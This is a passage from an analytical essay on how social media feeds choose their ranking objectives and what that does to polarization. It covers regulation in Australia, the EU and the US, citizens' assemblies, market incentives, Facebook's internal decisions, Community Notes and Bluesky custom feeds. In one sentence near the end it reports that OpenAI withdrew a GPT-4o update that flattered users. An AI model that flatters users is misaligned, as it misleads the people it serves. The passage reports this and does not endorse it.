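Bier said X had tried many such designs, and Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* summarises his doubts about them. People may not be able to express what they want through toggles, and even if they can, X may not be able to turn their settings into a matching feed. X would also have to decide whether someone who has switched off news should hear about an earthquake or a terrorist attack. Bier thought the controls X already offers, such as hiding a topic for 24 hours, mainly help power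 users.

X has a commercial reason to doubt controls that might reduce use, but the objections are reasonable. A slider for "politics" treats posts A and B alike, so a user can't ask for the councillor's explanation without the attack. A written prompt could make that distinction, but a user could also write one asking for more attacks on the other party.

Outside feeds, sometimes called middleware, let someone other than the platform decide how posts are ranked. Bluesky already allows this, and William Brady's team used the feature to run its experiment. A church, a newspaper or a university could offer its own ranking, and users could leave one they disliked without losing their contacts. The platform would have to share posts and perhaps users' histories with the feed's operator, which creates a privacy risk. Partisan groups could also run feeds, and people who prefer attacks on their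 opponents would probably subscribe to them.

Both approaches also depend on people changing a default. In 2023, when X offered everyone a chronological feed, only about a quarter of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study were using it. Their sample covers one platform, but the share is well below the 46% of YouGov respondents who said they prefer such feeds.

### A legal right to another feed

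On 25 November, Australia's parliament passed a law to make that choice easier, with a 12-month transition. Under the plan described in *My feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose between recommended posts and posts from accounts they follow. *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that most experts would have preferred algorithmic feeds to be opt-in.

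The user's choice of feed must last, whereas many services now offer a tab for followed accounts but return users to recommendations at the next visit. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) points out, however, that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts, but not the order in which they appear. If the detailed rules don't settle the order, a platform could comply and still rank those posts by predicted engagement. Even a strictly chronological feed would probably do little to reduce polarization, since switching ranking off changed no attitudes in the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X.

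The feed choice is part of a wider duty to prevent serious harm, which carries a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called the bill "a blank check for political censorship", and the US ambassador warned that vague definitions of harm would push platforms to censor lawful speech, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Their objection is much stronger against the duty to prevent harm than against the feed choice, because the feed choice leaves every post on the platform.

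### The European Union's Digital Services Act

The EU's rules, adopted in 2022, cover more of the steps from a system's objective to its effects. Articles 34, 35, 38 and 40 apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and any options for changing them |
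| 34 | Very large platforms must assess systemic risks every year, including harm to civic discourse and elections |
| 35 | They must reduce those risks, for example by adapting their recommenders |
| 38 | They must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user |
| 40 | They must give regulators and approved researchers access to data |

Article 38 has a gap like Australia's. A list of the country's most-liked posts can be made without profiling anyone, so it would satisfy the rule while ranking entirely by engagement. Articles 34 and 35 are broader, because a regulator could treat a divisive objective as a risk to civic discourse. But the law doesn't define civic discourse or set a limit on polarization, and the company makes the first assessment of its own product.

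The European Commission, which enforces these rules on the largest platforms, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended its investigation of X to the risks of the platform's recommender, including the switch to a system based on Grok. The Commission had opened a case on TikTok's recommender in December 2024, after Romania annulled the first round of a presidential election. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's design is addictive.

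National courts also apply the law. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed not based on profiling and to stop switching them back to the profiled one. Rules about disclosure and settings have been easier to enforce than a general duty to protect civic discourse, because a judge can check whether a setting persists.

### Limits on American law

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida's law and a Texas law against discrimination by viewpoint. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in speech when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not interfere to impose "its own vision of ideological balance".

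A company that adopts bridging voluntarily would therefore have strong constitutional protection, while a state that required bridging would probably lose in court. The majority expressly left open whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. If courts decide that such feeds are not speech, pure engagement ranking would be easier to regulate than ranking with a civic aim. Most feeds, however, combine users' behaviour with the company's standards. For example, X's weights for reports and blocks also reflect the company's judgement about what people should see.

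Several members of Congress want to make companies liable for what their algorithms recommend. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would remove that protection when a large platform fails to take reasonable care and its recommendations foreseeably cause bodily injury or death. The bill exempts chronological feeds.

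Such a law might deter companies from recommending posts that encourage violence. It wouldn't apply to ordinary polarization, because removing a platform's immunity matters only where some other rule makes the harm unlawful, and nobody can sue over becoming colder towards the other party. Public support for regulation may also have more to do with children than with politics. *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll that found a bipartisan majority for more rules, including age checks.

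The federal government has tried to influence AI assistants through what it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents.

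The disclosure is useful, as Grok's published prompts showed. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma to avoid and gives no equivalent from the right, so the government is supplying its own idea of neutrality. The order also doesn't clearly forbid an assistant to adapt to each user's politics, which is the behaviour that could polarize people.

Governments have their own interest in what people see, and an incumbent may prefer a calm public to a well-informed one. China's rules for recommenders, in force since March 2022, give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations but also require companies to promote "mainstream" values.

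### Whether lowering polarization is a legitimate aim

Supporters of feeds designed to reduce hostility argue that no neutral ranking exists. Chronological and engagement-based feeds both affect politics, so a company that declines to choose a civic objective is still making a choice with political effects. They think a company should state its aim openly and let people criticise it.

Opponents answer that a side effect differs from a goal. Most people accept that a new road changes which neighbours meet, but they would object if the council had planned the route to change how they vote. Facebook faced this objection in 2014, when its researchers published an experiment that had altered the emotional tone of 689,003 people's feeds for a week. The effect on what those people wrote was tiny, but the study caused an outcry because nobody had asked their permission. Some defenders pointed out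 that Facebook routinely changed its ranking without asking anyone, and that those changes might have affected moods more.

No option is neutral, so engagement ranking needs a justification too. This weakens the complaint but doesn't fully answer it, because some aims may still be unacceptable. How a system pursues its aim also matters. A feed that moves insults down, under a published rule that users can switch off, lets people form their own opinions of the posts they see. A system trained to raise thermometer ratings is harder to defend, because it would use whatever posts changed people's feelings, including misleading ones, and its designers might not know which posts had that effect.

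Another objection is that reducing polarization can protect injustice. In *A review and provocation* (2023), the communication scholars Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor criticise research on polarization for paying too little attention to inequality, since movements for equal rights also divide a society. The Freedom Riders challenged segregation on buses, and in a 1961 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans who had heard of them disapproved of what they were doing. A feed that required approval from both parties would probably have held back posts supporting the Riders.

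In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (2021), Jonathan Stray, who later led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, accepted that societies need conflict and proposed making it more constructive instead of suppressing it. This answers in principle the objection that depolarization suppresses necessary conflict, but a ranking formula can still suppress it, depending on what it penalizes. The ranking with the best overall record in the Challenge subtracted points for moral outrage, which people also express when they protest against police violence. Penalizing only threats, contempt and support for violence would avoid much of this problem, though it might reduce polarization less.

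A rule applied equally to both parties can also affect them unequally. Suppose 12% of one party's posts and 8% of the other's count as hostile, and a feed hides 90% of hostile posts. The first party loses 10.8% of its posts and the second loses 7.2%. The first party's supporters will call the rule biased, while its opponents will say the party behaved worse, and both could be right. A company that conceals this result will look partisan when somebody discovers it, so it makes sense to publish how much reach each party gets along with the rule.

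### Citizens' assemblies and outside audits

If neither companies nor governments can be trusted to set the objective, the public could choose it more directly. Facebook tried referendums between 2009 and 2012, and promised to follow the result if 30% of its users voted. In the last referendum, 88% of voters opposed the company's proposals, which included ending such votes. But only about 670,000 of its billion users had voted, so Facebook adopted the proposals.

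A citizens' assembly avoids the problem of turnout. Organisers draw a few hundred people by lot to resemble the population, pay them to hear evidence from several sides, and ask them for recommendations. The members own no shares in the company and don't face re-election. They could reasonably decide whether a feed should demote insults, or how much enjoyment to give up for less hostility. But they couldn't set the weight that a feed's ranking gives to replies, because its effect depends on the other weights and changes with each new model.

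Companies have tried limited versions of such assemblies. In 2022, Meta brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, Anthropic used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI assistant, then trained an experimental model on the result. In tests, it was less biased on nine social characteristics than a model trained on the company's own principles, and its political leanings were similar. In both cases, the company picked the question and could ignore the answer. An assembly would have more authority if a regulator convened it and the company had to adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why not. In the United States, even that requirement might conflict with *Moody*. A global platform would also receive differing recommendations from assemblies in different countries.

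Outside audits can check whether a company pursues the aim it has announced. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to be audited every year, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. Judging by Markey's figures for TikTok, reading the code is a weak method. Auditors would learn more from a randomised test comparing the current ranking with an alternative.

Such an audit needs a record of every change the company makes to the ranking during the audit, as Meta's emergency changes in 2020 showed. A regulator could require the company to keep that record, including any multiplier that applies to a single account, and give it to the auditor.

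## Whether market incentives rule out better objectives

Whoever chooses a feed's objective, the company still has to make money with it. Many critics of social media think that competition makes a less divisive feed unaffordable. Their argument runs as follows:

- A platform earns more when people spend more time on it.
- Divisive posts make people spend more time.
- A platform that shows fewer divisive posts loses users, or their time, to its rivals.
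- Therefore no platform will show fewer of them for long.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for small changes as well as large ones, and over years as well as weeks.

### Time spent now and users kept later

Facebook took in $86 billion in 2020, nearly all of it from selling ads, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Facebook can show more ads when users stay longer, so in the short run its revenue rises with time spent. In the long run, revenue also depends on retention, or whether people keep coming back.

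Short-term engagement and long-term revenue can favor different feeds. Suppose users spend 31 minutes a day on one feed, and 2.2% of them leave each month, while users of another spend 30 minutes a day and 2% leave. The average user stays about 45 months with the first feed and 50 months with the second, or roughly 705 hours and 750 hours of use. The first feed would show 3% more use in a two-week test but earn 6% less over the average user's time on it. During the test it would lose only about one more user in a thousand than the second, which is easy to overlook.

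Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. They judge a team's work over six to twelve months, by comparing users who got the team's changes with a group who did not.

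Engagement ranking increases use in long tests too, at least compared with a chronological feed. Several platforms told the workshop that users with roughly chronological feeds spent much less time and returned less often, even after months or years. In the 2020 election experiment, a chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A company that switched engagement ranking off entirely would lose substantial business.

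Adding quality measures to engagement ranking can reduce use of a platform at first but increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues give two cases. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

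Neither case was about political hostility. At Facebook, the terms that mattered most dealt with clickbait and with sites full of ads. People soon tire of both, but they may not tire of attacks on the other party.

Facebook has also deliberately accepted a loss of time spent on its site. When it introduced its formula for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in 2018, comments, likes and reshares had been falling for a year, and the company feared that people would eventually leave. As it had predicted, tests that August showed that people spent less time on the site, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The formula also rewarded outrage, so choosing retention over time spent did not make the feed less divisive. The decision does show that Facebook's managers would accept less time spent if they thought it would keep users.

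### Hiding toxic posts

The best experiment on the second premise supports it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues hid toxic (rude, disrespectful or hostile) posts from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The 742 participants installed a browser extension, according to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025).

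People who saw fewer toxic posts spent less time on the three sites and viewed less content and fewer advertisements. They moved some of their time to platforms where the extension did not work. Their own posts were also less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts hold people's attention by making them curious, even if they don't enjoy what they find.

A platform would therefore probably lose some advertising income in the first weeks. The loss after a year is harder to predict, because six weeks is later than the drop in YouTube's watch time but earlier than its recovery. If people post less toxic content when they see less of it, a change for all users might also make the site more pleasant. An experiment on a few hundred people cannot measure how that would affect retention.

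Toxic content is also a broader category than politically divisive content, since it includes insults about football. Experiments more directly about politics have given weaker and less consistent results. Piccardi and colleagues found some evidence that people shown fewer hostile posts on X liked fewer of the posts they saw. The feeds tested in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

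Facebook's experience with political posts suggests that removing a whole subject can fail commercially. According to Social Media Today, Zuckerberg had his engineers cut political content sharply, partly to revive growth, but engagement did not rise. The Washington Times (2023) reported from Facebook's internal documents that views of news publishers such as CNN and Fox News fell and complaints about misinformation grew. Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* adds that users were dissatisfied and gave less through the site's fundraising feature. Zuckerberg ended the harshest version of the cuts by the end of June 2022. People apparently wanted some of the politics that Facebook had removed, so this episode is weak evidence of how removing only the hostility would affect the business.

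### The Pareto frontier

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's result on X matters here because the market argument depends on the assumption that less hostility must cost money. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a Pareto frontier. Each possible ranking has a profit and a social effect, and a ranking is on the frontier if no other available ranking improves one without worsening the other.

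Suppose a platform's current ranking earns $100 million a year and its users rate their own party 40 degrees above the other one. A second ranking would earn $101 million with a gap of 39 degrees, and a third would earn $97 million with a gap of 37. The current ranking is not on the frontier, because the platform could earn more and narrow the gap by switching to the second. The owners would have to choose between money and a less divided public only when deciding whether to move from the second to the third, which would cost $4 million a year.

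The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's announcement warns against assuming that every platform is already on the frontier. The Challenge's own experiment is only suggestive, because total use fell slightly and nobody measured profit. X's 2026 change to replies may be another example of a platform that was not on the frontier. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) describes near-universal praise from users, but enthusiastic posts are poor evidence about revenue or hostility.

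A company seeking profit can miss a more profitable ranking. Ranking formulas often have hundreds of terms, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the industry has no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise long-term retention. Experiments are large and slow, so they can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights. The social score is even harder to measure. Companies record clicks automatically, but they need about 17,000 survey answers in each group to detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations in polarization. A company that never collects those answers will not notice when a ranking is better for both profit and the social score.

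Even a company that has found its most profitable ranking could probably reduce hostility a little at almost no cost. Let x be the strength with which it demotes hostile posts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the strongest version), and suppose that:

- profit lost, in percent = 2x²
- hostile posts removed, in percent = 10x

At full strength, the company loses 2% of its profit and removes 10% of hostile posts. At a tenth of that strength, it loses only 0.02% of its profit and removes 1% of hostile posts. The lost profit shrinks faster than the benefit because profit changes very little near its maximum. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever profit changes smoothly with the weights. So the market argument is much stronger against a feed that removes most hostility than against one that removes some.

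### Products that people use but wish did not exist

The third premise is about competition. People can't easily take their friends with them to another network, so a platform might keep its users even if its feed became less gripping. For the same reason, a badly behaved platform can keep its users too.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using American college students and real money. Economists usually measure what a product is worth to people by asking how much money they would need to give it up. This measures the product's value when everyone else keeps using it, and being the only one without an app can itself be unpleasant.

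A hypothetical student would be happiest if nobody had a certain app. Compared with that, being without it when all her classmates use it feels as bad to her as losing $50 a month, and using it along with them feels as bad as losing $10. She would therefore want $40 a month to quit while her classmates stay on it, and the usual method counts that amount as the app's benefit to her. But she would pay up to $10 a month for the app to disappear for everybody.

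In experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, TikTok and Instagram made students better off by the usual measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms. They call this a product market trap, in which active users would prefer the platform not to exist.

The finding undermines a common defence of engagement ranking, that people would leave if they disliked it. A product can have millions of daily users even if most of them would vote to abolish it. However, the study did not test any ranking objective, and students may want an app abolished for reasons unrelated to politics, such as lost sleep.

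It also has mixed implications for the third premise. If people stay because their friends are there, a platform has some room to make its feed calmer without losing accounts. But users can still spend less time on it, since most people have several apps on their phones. Participants in the toxicity experiment shifted time to other platforms within six weeks, without needing their friends to move too.

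This kind of loss depends on what rivals do. Suppose a platform that demotes hostile posts loses five minutes per user per day, four to a rival that doesn't demote them and one to sleep. If the rival also had to demote them, neither would gain time from the other, and each would lose about one minute. A change that is too expensive for one company to make alone could therefore be affordable if the whole industry made it. Competition is a reason for common rules, but it doesn't show that those rules would be costly.

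### What Facebook decided

Facebook's leaked documents are the fullest record of a company weighing these costs. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes a task force called Common Ground, which worked on polarization in 2017 and 2018. According to a 2016 presentation, Facebook's recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all joins to extremist groups.

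Facebook's Common Ground team tried to reduce the vilification of opponents rather than change people's opinions. Its ideas included letting moderators move a quarrel about vaccines from a parenting group into a temporary subgroup, and recommending a wider range of groups than people normally came across. The team warned that some of its proposals were "antigrowth" and would require Facebook to "take a moral stance".

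The team responsible for the news feed's integrity made a separate proposal, called Sparing Sharing. Under Facebook's metrics, someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more influence than someone who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were much more partisan than average. Like a cap on each person's reactions, Sparing Sharing would have limited the influence of these accounts, in this case by reducing the spread of posts they disproportionately favoured.

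Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other executives objected that the proposal could hurt enthusiastic but harmless users, such as Girl Scouts selling cookies. Kaplan later said he didn't remember using that example but had worried about publishers with keen followers. Zuckerberg approved the change at a fifth of the proposed strength and indicated that he didn't want to see more proposals like it. Common Ground later disbanded.

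Lost engagement was only one reason these efforts failed. Every major change had to pass "Eat Your Veggies", the staff's name for a review by the policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Kaplan thought some proposals were paternalistic. Executives also feared accusations of political bias. The United States had more far-right than far-left publishers, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservatives more. The market argument leaves out this kind of pressure. A company might reject a calmer ranking, even a profitable one, because a powerful party would lose reach.

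Facebook disputed the story. In *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020), the company's vice-president for integrity wrote that the article focused on a few rejected projects and ignored the many efforts that went ahead, and that the research had informed dozens of other changes. Horwitz and Seetharaman do mention some of these changes, including a boost for news that engaged a broad range of users. Both accounts can be accurate, since Facebook could have made dozens of small changes while rejecting larger ones.

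#### Posts "bad for the world"

Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with very wide reach were more likely to be rated bad. In a 2020 test, its staff trained a model to predict these answers and moved posts down the feed if the model predicted that users would call them bad. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that this worked but people opened Facebook less often, and that the team's summary gave that drop as the reason for trying a different approach.

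The next version covered more posts but demoted them less. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the earlier version had, but it did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

The hill-shaped profit curve predicts this result, in which only the strong demotion caused a visible loss. The result is also good evidence that a platform will sometimes demote popular posts for the sake of society. But Facebook accepted the social benefit it could get without such a loss and, on this evidence, turned down further benefit that would have required one. A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never decides on a change to the feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

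In the same weeks, Zuckerberg agreed that Facebook would give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers, as one of its emergency measures after the election. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but executives said they had always meant it to be temporary, and Facebook reversed the change, as Input reported.

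#### Weakening the 2018 formula

Facebook's data scientists also tried to fix the MSI formula. In April 2019 one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. The team later focused on downstream MSI, the bonus for posts likely to keep spreading through reshares. In early tests, removing this bonus for political and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook removed it for those posts in spring 2020.

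Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, she wrote that he was open to testing this but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI was the objective that staff wanted to correct.

Facebook went further on politics after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. It had faced criticism over protesters' use of the site to organise, and user surveys showed that people wanted less politics. In August 2021 it announced tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. According to an internal document quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale*, the change was more radical than announced, and Facebook stopped letting those predictions raise political posts at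 all.

Facebook replaced part of its objective for the subject where the harm seemed greatest. By the summer of 2022, it had dropped the harsher demotion of sensitive subjects but still put less emphasis on comments and shares. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would treat political posts more like other posts when they came from accounts people follow. Outsiders can't tell whether predicted comments and shares have regained their old weight.

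### Community Notes in late 2026

X runs Community Notes worldwide, and Meta introduced its own version in the United States in 2025, when it ended its fact-checking programme there. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. The public can't see the notes during the test, and professional fact-checking continues in those countries for now.

Meta says its American programme has more than 1.4 million contributors and has published over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the country saw a note in July. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares these figures with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the EU in 2025. The EU is a bigger market, but most of the difference is probably because software can attach a fact-check to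 every copy of a false post, while volunteers have to write and rate a note for each copy separately.

Political coverage is patchy:

- Of 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the November midterms, about a quarter concerned US politics, and many of the notes gave opinions or needless context instead of checking facts (Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*).
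- Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 carried a note, compared with 20.5% of such posts on X (Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*).
- The monitoring company NewsGuard found notes on just 13 of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the midterms on X, leaving 93.1% without one (The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026)).

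Meta responded to the Instagram figure by saying that it now labels twice as many posts a day as fact-checkers used to, and that its programme is new. Volunteers may be correcting different posts. NewsGuard and AFP chose which posts to examine, so their figures don't describe all false posts. Even so, both figures are consistent with the low publication rate for election notes in 2024.

Notes are also slow. On X, a helpful note appears a median of 15.3 hours after the post, and an average of 65.7 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). The median note reaches helpful status 6.2 hours after someone writes it, so much of the delay seems to come before then. Laprevotte cites research finding that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. A note that halved the remaining engagement would reduce the total by only 10%.

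AI systems may shorten the wait for a draft note, but they can't shorten the wait for human raters from both sides. Eight AI contributors wrote half of all the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to a count that Mündges cites. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) concludes that notes can reduce engagement with a post once they appear, but that delays limit their overall effect.

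The spread of Community Notes is weak evidence against the market argument because the system costs companies so little. Volunteers do most of the work, and the feed's objective stays the same. Meta even removed a signal other than engagement from its American ranking when it adopted this bridging system. A "false" rating from a fact-checker used to reduce a post's reach, but a note does not.

Using bridging to rank posts would be a bigger step. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, reports joining a test on X in which Grok ranked posts by their bridging potential, and says this made the feed much less polarized. But X's published formula is still a weighted sum of predicted actions, and one participant's impression can't show how many people had this feed or how it affected them.

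### Survey answers in the ranking

Platforms have made more use of predicted survey answers in their actual rankings. Five of the seven platforms in the 2024 workshop discussion said they already used surveys about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?"

The models that predict other users' answers are not very accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explains about 4% of the variation. A weak signal can still help when it covers billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms also said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence for this,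 and the companies at a workshop on such signals may be those that had the most success with them.

Facebook got a similar benefit by using taps on the small X in a post's corner to predict which posts people would dislike. In a 2022 analysis, ranking with these predictions reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10% and raised the share of people who said the feed led to useful political discussions.

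Survey signals are the clearest case of companies adopting an objective other than engagement because it may also be good for business. But these signals supplement engagement rather than replace it, and companies rarely say how much weight they give the answers. A platform can therefore truthfully claim to rank by what users value even if survey answers hardly affect the ranking.

### GreenEarth and feeds on Bluesky

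Because Bluesky runs on an open protocol, outside groups can try an objective there without convincing the company that it will be profitable. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's team are building GreenEarth, a free set of tools for making feeds with AI. They intend it to let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or design feeds that reduce hostility. Their announcement gives no usage figures.

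Tang, who has advised the project, says one of its aims is to let users ask for posts that frame environmental questions in terms of "climate justice" or of the biblical "creation care", and to use a language model to look for what connects the two. That might help people find common ground. It would also let them avoid the other side's language altogether.

Similar services already exist. Graze has released open-source software for personalised feeds and says it does not optimise for time on site. Bluesky's app Attie lets people describe the feed they want in ordinary language, according to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*.

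Feeds run by academics are still small. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed of academic papers with more than 1,000 users a day, and calls it the largest personalised feed of its kind run by academics. This shows that a university team can keep a feed going and that people will come back to it, but a feed for researchers who want papers is an easy case. Nobody has shown that many ordinary users would choose a depolarizing feed over one that entertains them more.

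### What has changed companies' objectives

Several forces could make a better objective more attractive. Their records differ a great deal.

| Force | Best-documented case | Change to a ranking objective |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users | YouTube's addition of watch time in 2012, Facebook's 2018 formula | New main objective |
| Staff | Facebook's demotion of posts "bad for the world", 2020 | New term, at reduced strength |
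| Reputation | Political posts on Facebook, 2021 | Comment and share predictions removed for one subject |
| Open protocols | Custom feeds on Bluesky | New objectives for users who choose them |
| Advertisers | Facebook boycott, 2020 | No clear case |
| Regulation | Dutch court ruling against Meta, 2025 | Alternative feed, but same default |
| Liability | – | No clear case |

The largest changes in objectives came from companies' own interest in keeping users, which contradicts the claim that market incentives prevent such changes. These changes were not always improvements. Facebook's 2018 change, for example, led to angrier content in its feed. YouTube's switch from clicks to a mixture of clicks and watch time is a more encouraging case. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

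Staff produced most of the proposals that would have reduced hostility. They usually failed when a change reduced visits or risked a political dispute, and succeeded when they could show that it would barely hurt the business or when it applied only to political and health content. Several of the people who argued for these changes at Facebook have since left the company.

Public criticism provides the clearest case of a company changing an objective against its apparent short-term interest. Facebook gave less weight to comments and shares on political posts after it was criticized over the Capitol attack, although the user surveys make it hard to tell whether it was protecting its reputation or responding to ordinary customer concerns. Among AI assistants, a comparable case is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Both companies were responding to a specific embarrassment.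 Such pressure fades when the news moves on, and Meta's 2025 announcement suggests that companies can reverse these decisions when the political climate changes.

Platforms cite advertisers as one reason for using quality signals, but the 2020 advertiser boycott of Facebook led to no documented change in its ranking formula. A company can also respond to advertisers' complaints by placing their ads next to other content.

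Lawsuits have so far done more to expose objectives than to change them. Internal documents from Massachusetts's 2023 case against Meta, for example, show that only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. A court would change companies' incentives more directly if it awarded damages for a ranking decision, but individuals cannot easily sue over polarization.

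Fines work in a similar way. If a calmer feed would cost a company 1% of its annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 6% would justify the change only if it made that fine about 17 percentage points less likely. A regulator that rarely fines companies, and usually fines them much less than the maximum, gives them far too little financial reason to change.

A rule for every large platform would be more promising than a penalty for one, because it would stop rivals from gaining the user time that a calmer feed loses. Tang hopes GreenEarth will show policymakers a working alternative, which they can then make the minimum standard for companies such as X. But a feed supported by volunteers or grants does not show what an advertising business can afford. Before imposing such a standard, a regulator would need to test it on an ad-funded platform and measure hostility, revenue and retention for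 at least a year.
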